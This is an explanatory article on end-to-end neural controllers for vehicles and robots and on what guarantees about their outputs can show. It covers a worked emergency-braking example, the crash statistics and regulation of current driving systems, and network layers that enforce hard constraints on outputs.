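# End-to-End Deep Learning Controllers and Guarantees on Their Outputs

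## What is an end-to-end controller, and what can a guarantee on its outputs say?

An end-to-end controller is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor readings into commands for a physical machine such as a car, a robot arm or an aircraft. A conventional design splits this job among separately engineered modules for recognising objects, predicting how they will move, planning a path and following it. Small networks could map road images to steering commands before modern deep learning. In a well-known later example, Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a network of 92,000 parameters to map raw camera images to torques at a robot's motors, for tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle (*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, 2015).

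Networks of this kind are hard to check by ordinary testing, because nobody wrote their behaviour down as rules and a test covers only the inputs tried. There are about 10^2466 possible grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per pixel. A guarantee instead covers every input in a stated set. How useful it is depends on the specification, which is the exact statement to be proved, and above all on whether that statement concerns the network's outputs or the machine's behaviour.

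### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the next command and any outside disturbance, determines what happens next. A controller rarely has direct access to the state. It receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and returns an action, also called a command. The policy is the function from the one to the other. Writing x for the state, o for the observation and u for the action, one time step looks like this:

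o_t = h(x_t, ξ_t),  u_t = π(o_t),  x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Here h is the sensor, π is the policy, f is the plant's dynamics, and ξ is anything outside the state that alters the reading, such as lighting or weather. Substituting each equation into the next gives x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(h(x_t, ξ_t))), the closed loop of controller and plant. Each command changes the state, and the new state changes the next image, so the controller's past outputs help determine its later inputs.

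Many policies also have memory. Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026), in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, trained a four-rotor drone to fly to the spot where a given photograph was taken. A single frame doesn't show how fast the drone is moving, so the network keeps an internal record from step to step. Removing that record raised the prediction error of the image-processing part nearly twelvefold. A proof about such a drone has to include the contents of the memory as part of the state.

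A much simpler machine will serve as the running example. It comes from an emergency-braking benchmark that Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced, and the constants below are those that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, read out of the released model. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The controller issues a brake command u between 0 and 1, and the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s². Commands follow at 20 per second, so each step lasts 0.05 s:

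d_{t+1} = d_t − 0.05 v_t

v_{t+1} = v_t − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u_t)

The car may start anywhere from 0 to 60 m away, at any speed from 0 to 30 m/s. The specification is that the speed reaches zero before the distance does. In the benchmark itself, one network estimates the distance d from a 32-by-32-pixel camera frame, and another computes u from that estimate and the true speed.

### Two meanings of "end to end"

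Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded". In its strict sense, a single trained network maps raw sensor data to actuator commands, as in Levine and colleagues' robot. Much current driving research uses a looser sense, in which the system may contain recognisable perception and prediction parts and may output a planned path for a conventional controller to follow, as long as the whole system is trained for the final driving task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly distinguishes "action-only" models, which map sensor data directly to low-level actions, from "perception-action" models, whose training also supervises what they perceive.

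Few systems fully meet the strict definition, as three examples from drone flight show. The drone of Nascivera and colleagues outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional low-level controller converts into motor commands. Its image features come from a general-purpose network that the researchers kept frozen. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone that reached 21 m/s and computes the four motor commands directly, without a low-level controller. But its visual input is a black-and-white mask of the racing gates, which a separate network extracts from the camera frame. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a learned racing policy that also outputs motor commands but receives no images, only 24 numbers such as position, velocity and the location of the next gate. The braking car also meets only a looser definition, because it joins a perception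 network to a control network.

The difference determines what a guarantee can cover. A bound on a planned path does not bound the steering angle, and a bound on requested thrust leaves the motor controller to be checked separately. The inputs matter even more. A proof about a policy with 24 numerical inputs has to cover ranges of 24 physical quantities. For a policy that takes images, Cai and colleagues note that there is no known way to state mathematically which images the real world can produce from a given state.

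### How a policy learns, and what training leaves open

Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. In operation, small errors can carry the machine into states that the recordings do not cover. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed a family of control problems in which the plant damps out disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. They proved that any learning method that sees only expert data and returns a smooth, deterministic policy can still make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this problem, as can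 training on sufficiently varied expert data. Low error on the expert's recordings is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how well the policy will perform in closed loop.

Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, scores the outcome with a reward, and adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), developers of driving systems commonly use imitation first to get a competent baseline, then reinforcement learning to address rare and dangerous situations. Nascivera and colleagues trained their drone in the same order, and it completed 64.8% of 1,000 simulated test flights after imitation and 82.3% after reinforcement learning.

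The reward in that project subtracted 20 points for a failed flight and added 10 for a successful one. The finished policy still crashed in 89 of the 1,000 flights and ran out of time in 88. A penalty like this is a soft constraint, which training encourages but nothing enforces. A hard constraint is a condition that every output meets by construction, whatever the input. Min and Azizan (2024) stress in *HardNet* that penalties don't guarantee compliance, especially on inputs far from the training data, where an engineer would most want a guarantee.

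### How firm is a guarantee?

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place a third level between hard and soft constraints, where a condition holds with at least a stated probability. They add that real systems mix the levels, typically with hard limits on the commands and possibly softer ones on the states. This matters for safety because whether a system collides depends on its states, where the limits may be softer.

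A worst-case guarantee covers every starting state and every disturbance in a stated set, however unlikely. A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures but limits how often they occur. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each time step separately, and the braking benchmark runs for up to 238 steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, then without further assumptions a 238-step run is only guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 0.762. The probability also applies only to a particular distribution of situations. The image-guided drone crashed 89 times in 1,000 flights through one collection of scanned buildings and 53 times in 1,000 through another, though it had trained in none of the test buildings. These are measured crash rates, and turning either into a guarantee would require assuming that future flights resemble the sample.

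A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Definitions vary a little between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats finishing in finite time as a separate requirement, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes it in completeness and also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), completeness means only that the verifier recognises every true property as true, so a useless program that answered "proved" to everything would still be complete.

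Safety requires soundness, which is easy to achieve if one accepts many answers of "unknown". Suppose the last stage of a network takes a hidden value z between 0 and 1, adds it to 0.5 and then subtracts the same z. The output is always 0.5. A method that tracks only ranges, without recording that both z's are the same number, gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. This range is an over-approximation, a set that contains every true output and possibly other values. The method therefore cannot confirm that the output stays between 0 and 1, even though it does. The method is sound but incomplete, and it returns "unknown" because its calculation is loose, which is not evidence that the network is dangerous.

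### Four claims about a controller

The weakest useful guarantee is that every output lies in a fixed set U, written π(o) ∈ U for all observations o. For the braking car, U is the interval from 0 to 1. The control network ends in a clamp, which replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1, so the guarantee can be proved without knowing the weights, the training data or the camera. It holds even for deliberately corrupted images. Min and Azizan point out that standard components already enforce such limits. A sigmoid, for instance, is a smooth function that maps any number to a value between two limits. The drone of Nascivera and colleagues also has bounded outputs, with all four between −1 and 1, and they stayed within those limits in all 89 of its crashes.

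A more ambitious guarantee uses a set that depends on the input: π(o) ∈ U(o). For the car, a sensible rule is to brake at least hard enough to stop within the remaining distance d if the braking stays constant. Constant deceleration a stops a car in v²/(2a) metres, so the rule is u ≥ (v²/(2d) − 2.53)/5.40. At 60 m and 25 m/s, the command must be at least 0.50. However, a controller that works from images has only an estimate of d. If the true distance is 50 m but the perception network estimates 60 m, a layer that enforces the rule perfectly will accept a command of 0.50 when 0.69 is needed.

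A third kind of claim limits how much the output can change when the input changes. The bound is ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ L‖o − o′‖ for every pair of inputs, and the smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. If L is small, altering a few pixels cannot switch the car from full braking to none, but the braking may still be wrong. For example, a controller that always outputs u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible, and its output stays between 0 and 1. From 60 m at 30 m/s, it still drives the car into the obstacle at about 24 m/s.

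Only a claim about the closed loop covers whether the car hits the obstacle. Cai and colleagues define safety using the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting points. The system is safe up to a given step if that set includes no unsafe states up to then. Akinwande and colleagues also require the car to reach its goal, which here is a standstill. A related claim, stability, is that the state stays near a desired point or settles there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. Checking any of these claims requires a model of the plant, and a model of the camera too if the controller uses one. The checks are also harder to compute. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification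 in Control*, explains that the outputs at one step influence the inputs at the next, so any looseness in the bounds compounds.

The four claims are only roughly in order of increasing strength. A sensitivity limit does not imply an input-dependent bound, and the first three claims, even together, do not imply the fourth without the equations of the plant.

### What the brakes allow

Full braking slows the car at 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. At 30 m/s that is about 56.7 m. (Updating in steps of 0.05 s adds roughly 0.75 m.) A car that is 50 m from the obstacle at that speed will therefore hit it at about 10 m/s, even with the brake fully on from the first instant. The input-dependent rule above requires a command of 1.20, which the brake cannot deliver, so the set of permitted outputs is empty. Min and Azizan's method for building constraints into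 a network assumes that at least one permitted output exists for every input. That assumption fails here, whatever the network's architecture or training.

About 32% of the benchmark's starting region satisfies v² > 15.86d, and every possible controller fails from those states. A closed-loop guarantee must therefore specify the starting states it covers. The curve v² = 15.86d, where stopping is just possible, is the natural place to begin a proof that holds for all time.

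On the other side of that curve, whether the car stops in time depends on the network. At 60 m and 30 m/s, the car can still stop with between two and three metres to spare. If the controller outputs u = 0 for the first two steps and brakes fully from then on, the car stops about half a metre short of the obstacle. If it outputs u = 0 for three steps, a delay of 0.15 s, the car hits the obstacle, even though all three commands lie between 0 and 1, as the clamp guarantees. Safety needs its own proof because it depends on the network, the brakes, the sensor and the starting state together, and the output bound covers only the network.

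## Where are end-to-end controllers used today, and what evidence of safety comes with them?

End-to-end networks now control customers' cars, vehicles that carry paying passengers, legged robots and racing drones. Many developers also keep another safeguard in place, often a human driver. As evidence of safety, developers cite simulation scores, road miles and crash comparisons, which show how often things have gone wrong so far. This evidence can be strong, but it depends on what the developer counted and on whether future driving will resemble past driving.

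### From ALVINN to walking robots

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units that steered a van from a coarse camera image and a laser range image. In 2016 engineers at NVIDIA trained a network of about 250,000 parameters on some 72 hours of human driving. The network took a camera frame and returned only the inverse of the turning radius, so something else had to control the speed. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that early systems of this kind handled only fairly simple highway driving. They credit the revival in the 2020s to millions of hours of driving recorded by large fleets.

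The networks that control robot arms have also grown. Levine and colleagues' bottle-capping network had 92,000 parameters, whereas OpenVLA, released in 2024, has about 7 billion. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and returns movements. Its developers trained it on roughly 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. It picks each number in its command from 256 values spanning the range common in the training data, so no command can fall outside that range. Movements within the range may still be too fast or too forceful beside a person, because the range reflects what the recorded robots did.

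Humanoid robots now use the same methods. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla trains its Optimus robot by imitation and by reinforcement learning in simulation, and by 2025 was using it for inspection and light assembly in its Fremont factory. NVIDIA trains its GR00T model on human motion capture, simulated episodes and real demonstrations. The survey gives no failure rate for either and lists safety validation among the open problems.

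Legged robots are usually trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that varies friction, weight and terrain. The policy typically takes joint angles and body orientation as input and outputs target joint angles, which a conventional controller at each joint converts into torques. Racing drones can fly without such a controller, and in 2025 one from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi. Race results are good evidence of skill, but racing teams can accept a crash rate that would be unacceptable on a road.

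### The driving systems of late 2026

Engineers classify driving automation by how it divides responsibility between the driver and the system. A Level 2 system needs a human driver to supervise it at all times, however capable its software is, while a Level 4 system needs no driver within a defined area.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, lists eight cameras as its main inputs, with motion sensors and GPS for additional functions. Nebot and Berrio Perez report in their survey that version 12, released in 2024, replaced the hand-written driving code with a single network. They add that the system runs at about 36 cycles per second and that version 14 also uses microphones. They say version 14 is roughly 30 times the scale of version 12 but give no absolute figure. Training uses imitation and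 then reinforcement learning, the usual order. Their survey describes a network that extends to vehicle actuation, while Tesla refers to a "driving trajectory", so a proof would first need to establish what the network outputs.

The main check on FSD is the driver. A cabin camera and steering-wheel sensors track the driver's attention, and if the driver ignores escalating warnings, the car slows to a stop. Automatic emergency braking can also intervene. Tesla argues in the filing that the system should not be judged on its manoeuvres alone, because monitoring, driver education and limits on the system also contribute to the result. That is reasonable for a Level 2 product, but it means the crash record reflects the combined performance of the network and the driver.

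NVIDIA publishes far more about its model, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which has 34 billion parameters. About 32 billion of them interpret the scene and 2.3 billion generate the motion. For driving, the model takes four frames from each of six cameras, the car's recent movement and optional text. It returns a written explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The training data include about 115,000 hours of driving video. NVIDIA (2026) describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement between the explanation and the action. Internally, the model represents a path as a series of accelerations and curvatures for a simplified vehicle that can move only in the direction it faces. The simplified vehicle could therefore follow any path the model generates, but the path may still lead to a collision.

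Developers use this model to train smaller ones rather than running it in a car. It needs about 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版, 2026), a Japanese account of an industry summit in September, puts the in-car version at about 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. The smaller network is a different function from the large one, so test results for the large one don't automatically apply to it.

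In the car, the end-to-end network runs beside a conventional, modular driving system. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, shows safety guardrails that forward the end-to-end plan if it is valid and otherwise select a fallback plan from the modular system (NVIDIA (2025)). NVIDIA calls the modular system "safety-certified". The certificates in the Halos brief cover areas such as the operating system and the development process. They provide assurance that the computer will run the network correctly, but not that the network's plan is good.

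Wayve, a London company, is more sceptical of hand-written safeguards because, its engineers say, rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, according to IT之家's *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. In September Wayve and Uber launched rides in London. Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised, and Lewis (2026) confirms in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that drivers remain on board. Later that month Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). The carmaker Rivian is also training an end-to-end model, which uses data from 11 cameras, five radars and a laser sensor to output a trajectory.

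Tesla has gone furthest in removing the driver from an end-to-end system. It began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In September 2026 it put a few driverless Cybercabs into paid service there, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*.

### What the developers' numbers show

NVIDIA's public results come mostly from simulation and recorded drives. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the large model's path differed from the one driven by 0.91 m on average. That average uses only the closest of six candidate paths, though a car has to follow one. A closed-loop simulator is a better test, and in one the model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 over 913 scenarios, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its smaller predecessor. The ranges overlap, and neither score can be converted into crashes per mile. NVIDIA also reports road tests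 of the first Alpamayo model, with a delay of 99 milliseconds per decision. A car moving at 30 m/s covers about 3 m in that time, which is more than the margin of the braking car that starts 60 m from its obstacle.

Tesla's strength, by contrast, is its very large road record. By early 2026 its customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. (Nebot and Berrio Perez's figure of "tens of billion miles" is too high.) About 4.4 billion of those miles were in North America, where there were 830 major collisions, or one per 5.3 million miles. With that many collisions, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of only about 7% either way, which matters much less than whether the rate is compared fairly with others.

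Tesla claims that FSD is about seven times safer than the average US driver, but the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Nebot and Berrio Perez compared FSD with Teslas that people drive manually with those features on, and found it 1.7 times safer. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same correction to Tesla's highway figures and found it 1.8 times safer.

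Even that comparison is imperfect, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and 63% of its North American miles in 2025 were on highways, against 46% for manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. In its European filing, Tesla therefore compares similar roads and finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in those manually driven cars. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

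Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, raises further objections to Tesla's report. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while US regulators use 30 seconds. A violent crash can destroy the equipment that would report it. Tesla also gives no separate count of deaths. Koopman concludes that readers cannot tell from the report whether FSD is more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions.

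Federal crash filings provide a limited outside check on safety. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The count combines FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in later filings. Both sets of filings are redacted, and without the mileage and software version behind each crash, outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for FSD.

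Waymo's evidence is easier to interpret because its cars have no supervising driver. Koopman cites the company's figure of 79% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers, and considers Waymo's benchmark much more careful than Tesla's. However, Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and laser sensors and operate in closely controlled service areas, and Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast them with Tesla's end-to-end approach. Their record is evidence that driverless cars can be safe, but it is weaker evidence about camera-only end-to-end networks.

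### How many miles are enough?

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability p of a failure, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this is below 5%, a record of n miles without a failure rules out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. So after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile.

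*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to the US death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also quotes. A fleet of 100 test cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

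The same formula can be used to judge smaller records, such as the 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" that Tesla's AI chief cited in July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

| Record | Failures counted | Highest rate consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles | No "notable" incidents | 1 per 127,000 miles |
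| 793,000 miles by Tesla engineers in Europe | No collisions attributed to FSD | 1 per 265,000 miles |
| 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities | No safety-critical events | 1 per 77,000 tests |
| 275 million miles | No deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

Tesla estimates that US vehicles average about one major collision per 0.7 million miles. Neither mileage record above is long enough to show that FSD beats this average. About 2.1 million miles without a notable incident would be enough, if "notable incident" covers every major collision. The scenario tests repeat a fixed set of roundabouts, crossings and junctions, so the 230,000 tests are not 230,000 independent samples of European driving.

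The required distance is shortest when there are no deaths. After one death, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. After four, it is about 840 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles.

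Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that distance. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list objected to the size of the fleet, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take only 14 years. Tesla's customers had already driven almost that far by early 2026, so distance is no longer the main obstacle for a company with millions of cars.

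Software updates remain a problem. Tesla's newer cars drove 1.9 billion FSD miles in North America in 2025. At that pace the fleet takes about seven weeks to cover 275 million miles, so a company that updates its network more often than that never completes even the simplest test on a single version. Counting the old version's miles towards the new one means assuming that the update made nothing worse. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to any input, whereas with separate modules, engineers might argue that a change to one doesn't affect the others.

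Developers can compare versions in "shadow mode", where the new network computes commands without controlling the car. This helps find disagreements between the versions, but it does not test the closed loop, because the new network's commands never affect its later inputs.

The mix of driving changes too. In the critical commentary *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) calculates from Tesla's reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City driving is harder, so average safety could worsen even if the network stayed the same.

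### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, as in Europe. The other, a technical regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States.

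Both regulations require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). While the texts were being drafted, Japan's representative reported that they relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs). A company could include a formal proof in its safety case, but the rules do not require one. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the regulations as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

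Supervised systems such as FSD fall under the older UN Regulation No. 171, which does set numerical limits. Tesla is seeking exemptions from it under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which covers new technologies that don't fit existing rules. Tesla argues that a network trained on human driving is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". Its requests include permission to exceed the limit on sideways acceleration and, in some cases, the detected speed limit. About 70,000 people in five European countries were using FSD by late August 2026, according to EVwire.

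US regulators act mainly after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates defects and can require recalls. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into whether about 2.9 million Teslas may fail to obey traffic signals and stop signs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Such an investigation can find dangerous behavior that would not show up in an average crash rate.

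Aviation comes closest to requiring mathematical proof. Guidance for conventional flight software already lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that a model remains stable and robust throughout its defined operating conditions. Formal methods are one possible way to show this, but they are not compulsory.

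### Is statistical evidence enough?

The best argument for relying on statistics is that road data come from the actual car, with its real cameras, tyres and surroundings. A proof covers only a model of these, and no complete model of the camera exists. Governments also license human drivers without a proof, using a short test and then their driving record. If a driverless fleet has far fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, requiring a proof before it can expand could lead to avoidable deaths.

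Kalra and Paddock nevertheless concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars are released. People on the road bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the others, but every car in a fleet runs the same network, so a fault that appears in a certain kind of low sunlight could affect thousands of cars on the same afternoon. A fleet can also have a very good average safety record and still be dangerous at a particular junction.

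Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. A large record of driverless operation, compared with a well-matched human benchmark, is good evidence about the average crash rate of one software version on the roads it has driven. It is weak evidence about the next version, a new city or a specific rare event. For fleets that still have a driver, the record is also weak evidence about what the network would do alone.

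Some narrower safety claims can be established without road testing. Sideways acceleration in a bend is the speed squared times the curvature of the path, and Tesla's filing uses 3 m/s² as the regulatory threshold. At 25 m/s, a controller meets that limit if it never commands a bend tighter than about 208 m in radius. For a model that outputs curvature, as Alpamayo does internally, clamping that output would enforce the limit for every possible image, as long as the speed reading is right and the car follows the command. Tesla objects that such limits can also forbid safe manoeuvres.

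## Can a network be built so that it cannot output a forbidden action?

A network can be built this way if its designers can write down the set of permitted actions and that set is never empty. The usual method adds a final layer that leaves a permitted action unchanged and moves any other action into the set. The guarantee follows from the layer's formula, so it holds for any weights, even those of an untrained network.

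### Ordinary layers and penalties

Besides the clamp and the sigmoid, other standard layers enforce simple limits. Tanh, an S-shaped function, keeps each output between −1 and 1, and engineers can rescale that range to match a motor's. A softmax layer turns any list of numbers into positive proportions that add up to 1, which would suit a controller that divides a fixed braking force among four wheels.

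These limits are fixed, but many safety rules change with the situation or link several outputs. For example, the braking car's minimum command depends on its speed and distance. A training penalty can express such rules but does not enforce them, because a small violation can lower the total loss if it lets the network fit the rest of the data better.

Min and Azizan tested hard constraints on a curve that had to stay out of certain regions. Their networks learned the curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and were tested from −2 to 2. The worst violation averaged 3.16 for an ordinary network and 3.70 for one trained with penalties. A network with a hard constraint had no violations, and its mean squared error was 0.16, against 2.36 with penalties. The gain in accuracy came from the unseen part of the range. When the training points covered the whole range, the hard-constrained network's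 error was 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 with penalties.

### Projection onto one constraint

Suppose the network's raw output is a vector f, and the final output y must satisfy one linear inequality, aᵀy ≤ b. Both a and b may depend on the input. The boundary aᵀy = b is a flat surface, and the vector a points straight out of the permitted side. If f breaks the rule, the nearest permitted point is therefore y = f − ta for some positive number t. Substituting this into the equation for the boundary gives

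aᵀf − t‖a‖² = b, so t = (aᵀf − b)/‖a‖².

If f already obeys the rule, t should be zero. The function ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, covers both cases:

P(f) = f − a·ReLU(aᵀf − b)/‖a‖².

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least x times the second and x is the input, so a = [−1, x] and b = 0. At x = 1, the raw output [3, 5] breaks this rule. Since aᵀf − b = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, t = 1 and the layer returns [3, 5] − [−1, 1] = [4, 4]. At x = 2, the layer would change the same raw output to [4.4, 2.2].

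For the braking car at 60 m and 25 m/s, the minimum command is about 0.50. The layer would increase a raw command from 0.30 to about 0.50, but would leave a raw command of 0.80 unchanged.

### Several constraints at once

Most machines have several rules, and correcting one violation can cause another. HardNet, Min and Azizan's design, makes all the corrections in a single step. It takes rules of the form b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x), where each row of the matrix A defines one linear combination of the outputs, and b_l and b_u hold the lower and upper limits. The layer computes

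P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by A shows that a combination below its lower limit moves exactly to that limit, one above its upper limit moves to the upper limit, and the others keep their values. The result is not always the nearest permitted point. Finding that point generally requires solving an optimisation problem for every output.

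The formula assumes that, for every input, at least one output satisfies all the rules. It also assumes that the matrix A has full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. A network with two outputs can therefore have at most two rows, each with a lower and an upper limit.

The formula can fail when A does not have full row rank. For example, suppose a single output has two upper limits, y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2. Both rows of A equal 1, so the inverse in the formula does not exist. Its standard substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, averages the corrections for the two limits. A raw output of 1.5 exceeds the first limit by 0.5 and is within the second, so it is lowered by only 0.25, to 1.25, which is still above the first limit.

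### What the network can still learn

A good design should also leave the network able to learn any permitted behaviour, since a network that always outputs the same permitted action satisfies every rule but is useless. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough ordinary network can match any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps this property for every continuous function that satisfies the rules, provided that A varies continuously with the input and the two assumptions hold.

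The proof compares a permitted target function g with a raw network f that is close to it. Since g obeys the rules, f can break them only to the extent that it differs from g, so the correction must be small too. In symbols,

‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖)·‖g − f‖.

The factor in brackets has a finite maximum K over the region, so if the raw network is within ε/K of the target, the corrected network is within ε of it.

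This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The factor can also be large. If A has the nearly parallel rows [1, 0] and [1, 0.01], the bound allows the corrected network's error to be about 400 times the raw network's. True nearest-point projection avoids this problem when the permitted set is convex (the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set), because it never increases the distance to a permitted target. However, it again requires solving an optimisation problem.

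### Other designs

Min and Azizan compare HardNet with several earlier methods, including DC3. DC3 computes some outputs from the others so that all the equations hold, then takes gradient steps to shrink any violations of the inequalities. It can handle nonlinear rules, but a limited number of steps may not remove every violation. In the curve experiment, its worst violation was still 2.31. On an optimisation task with 100 variables, it had no violations at the end, but training took 2.7 times as long as HardNet's.

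RAYEN starts from a point inside the permitted set and limits how far the output can move from it. This works for many convex sets, but the set must be the same for every input, because each new set would need a new interior point. POLICE adjusts the network's weights so that, within a chosen region, the output is exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. It can therefore enforce equations but not limits such as "brake at least this hard".

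*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's limit on the number of linear rules. If the raw output breaks a rule, the CAffNet layer goes through groups of rules, each containing no more rules than the network has outputs. For each group, it computes a candidate output that meets those rules with equality. It discards candidates that break any other rule and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. At least one candidate always remains. If the permitted set is bounded, for instance, it has corners, and each corner is a candidate because it is where as many boundaries meet as there are outputs. A second trained network can shift a candidate along a boundary, so the result need not be the point on that boundary nearest the raw output.

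The drawback is the number of groups, which reached 1,023 in one test with 11 inequalities and five outputs. A lighter version that keeps only single inequalities and the largest groups reduced this to 473 and cut computing time by about 45%. With two outputs, the only groups are single inequalities and pairs, so the lighter version saves nothing.

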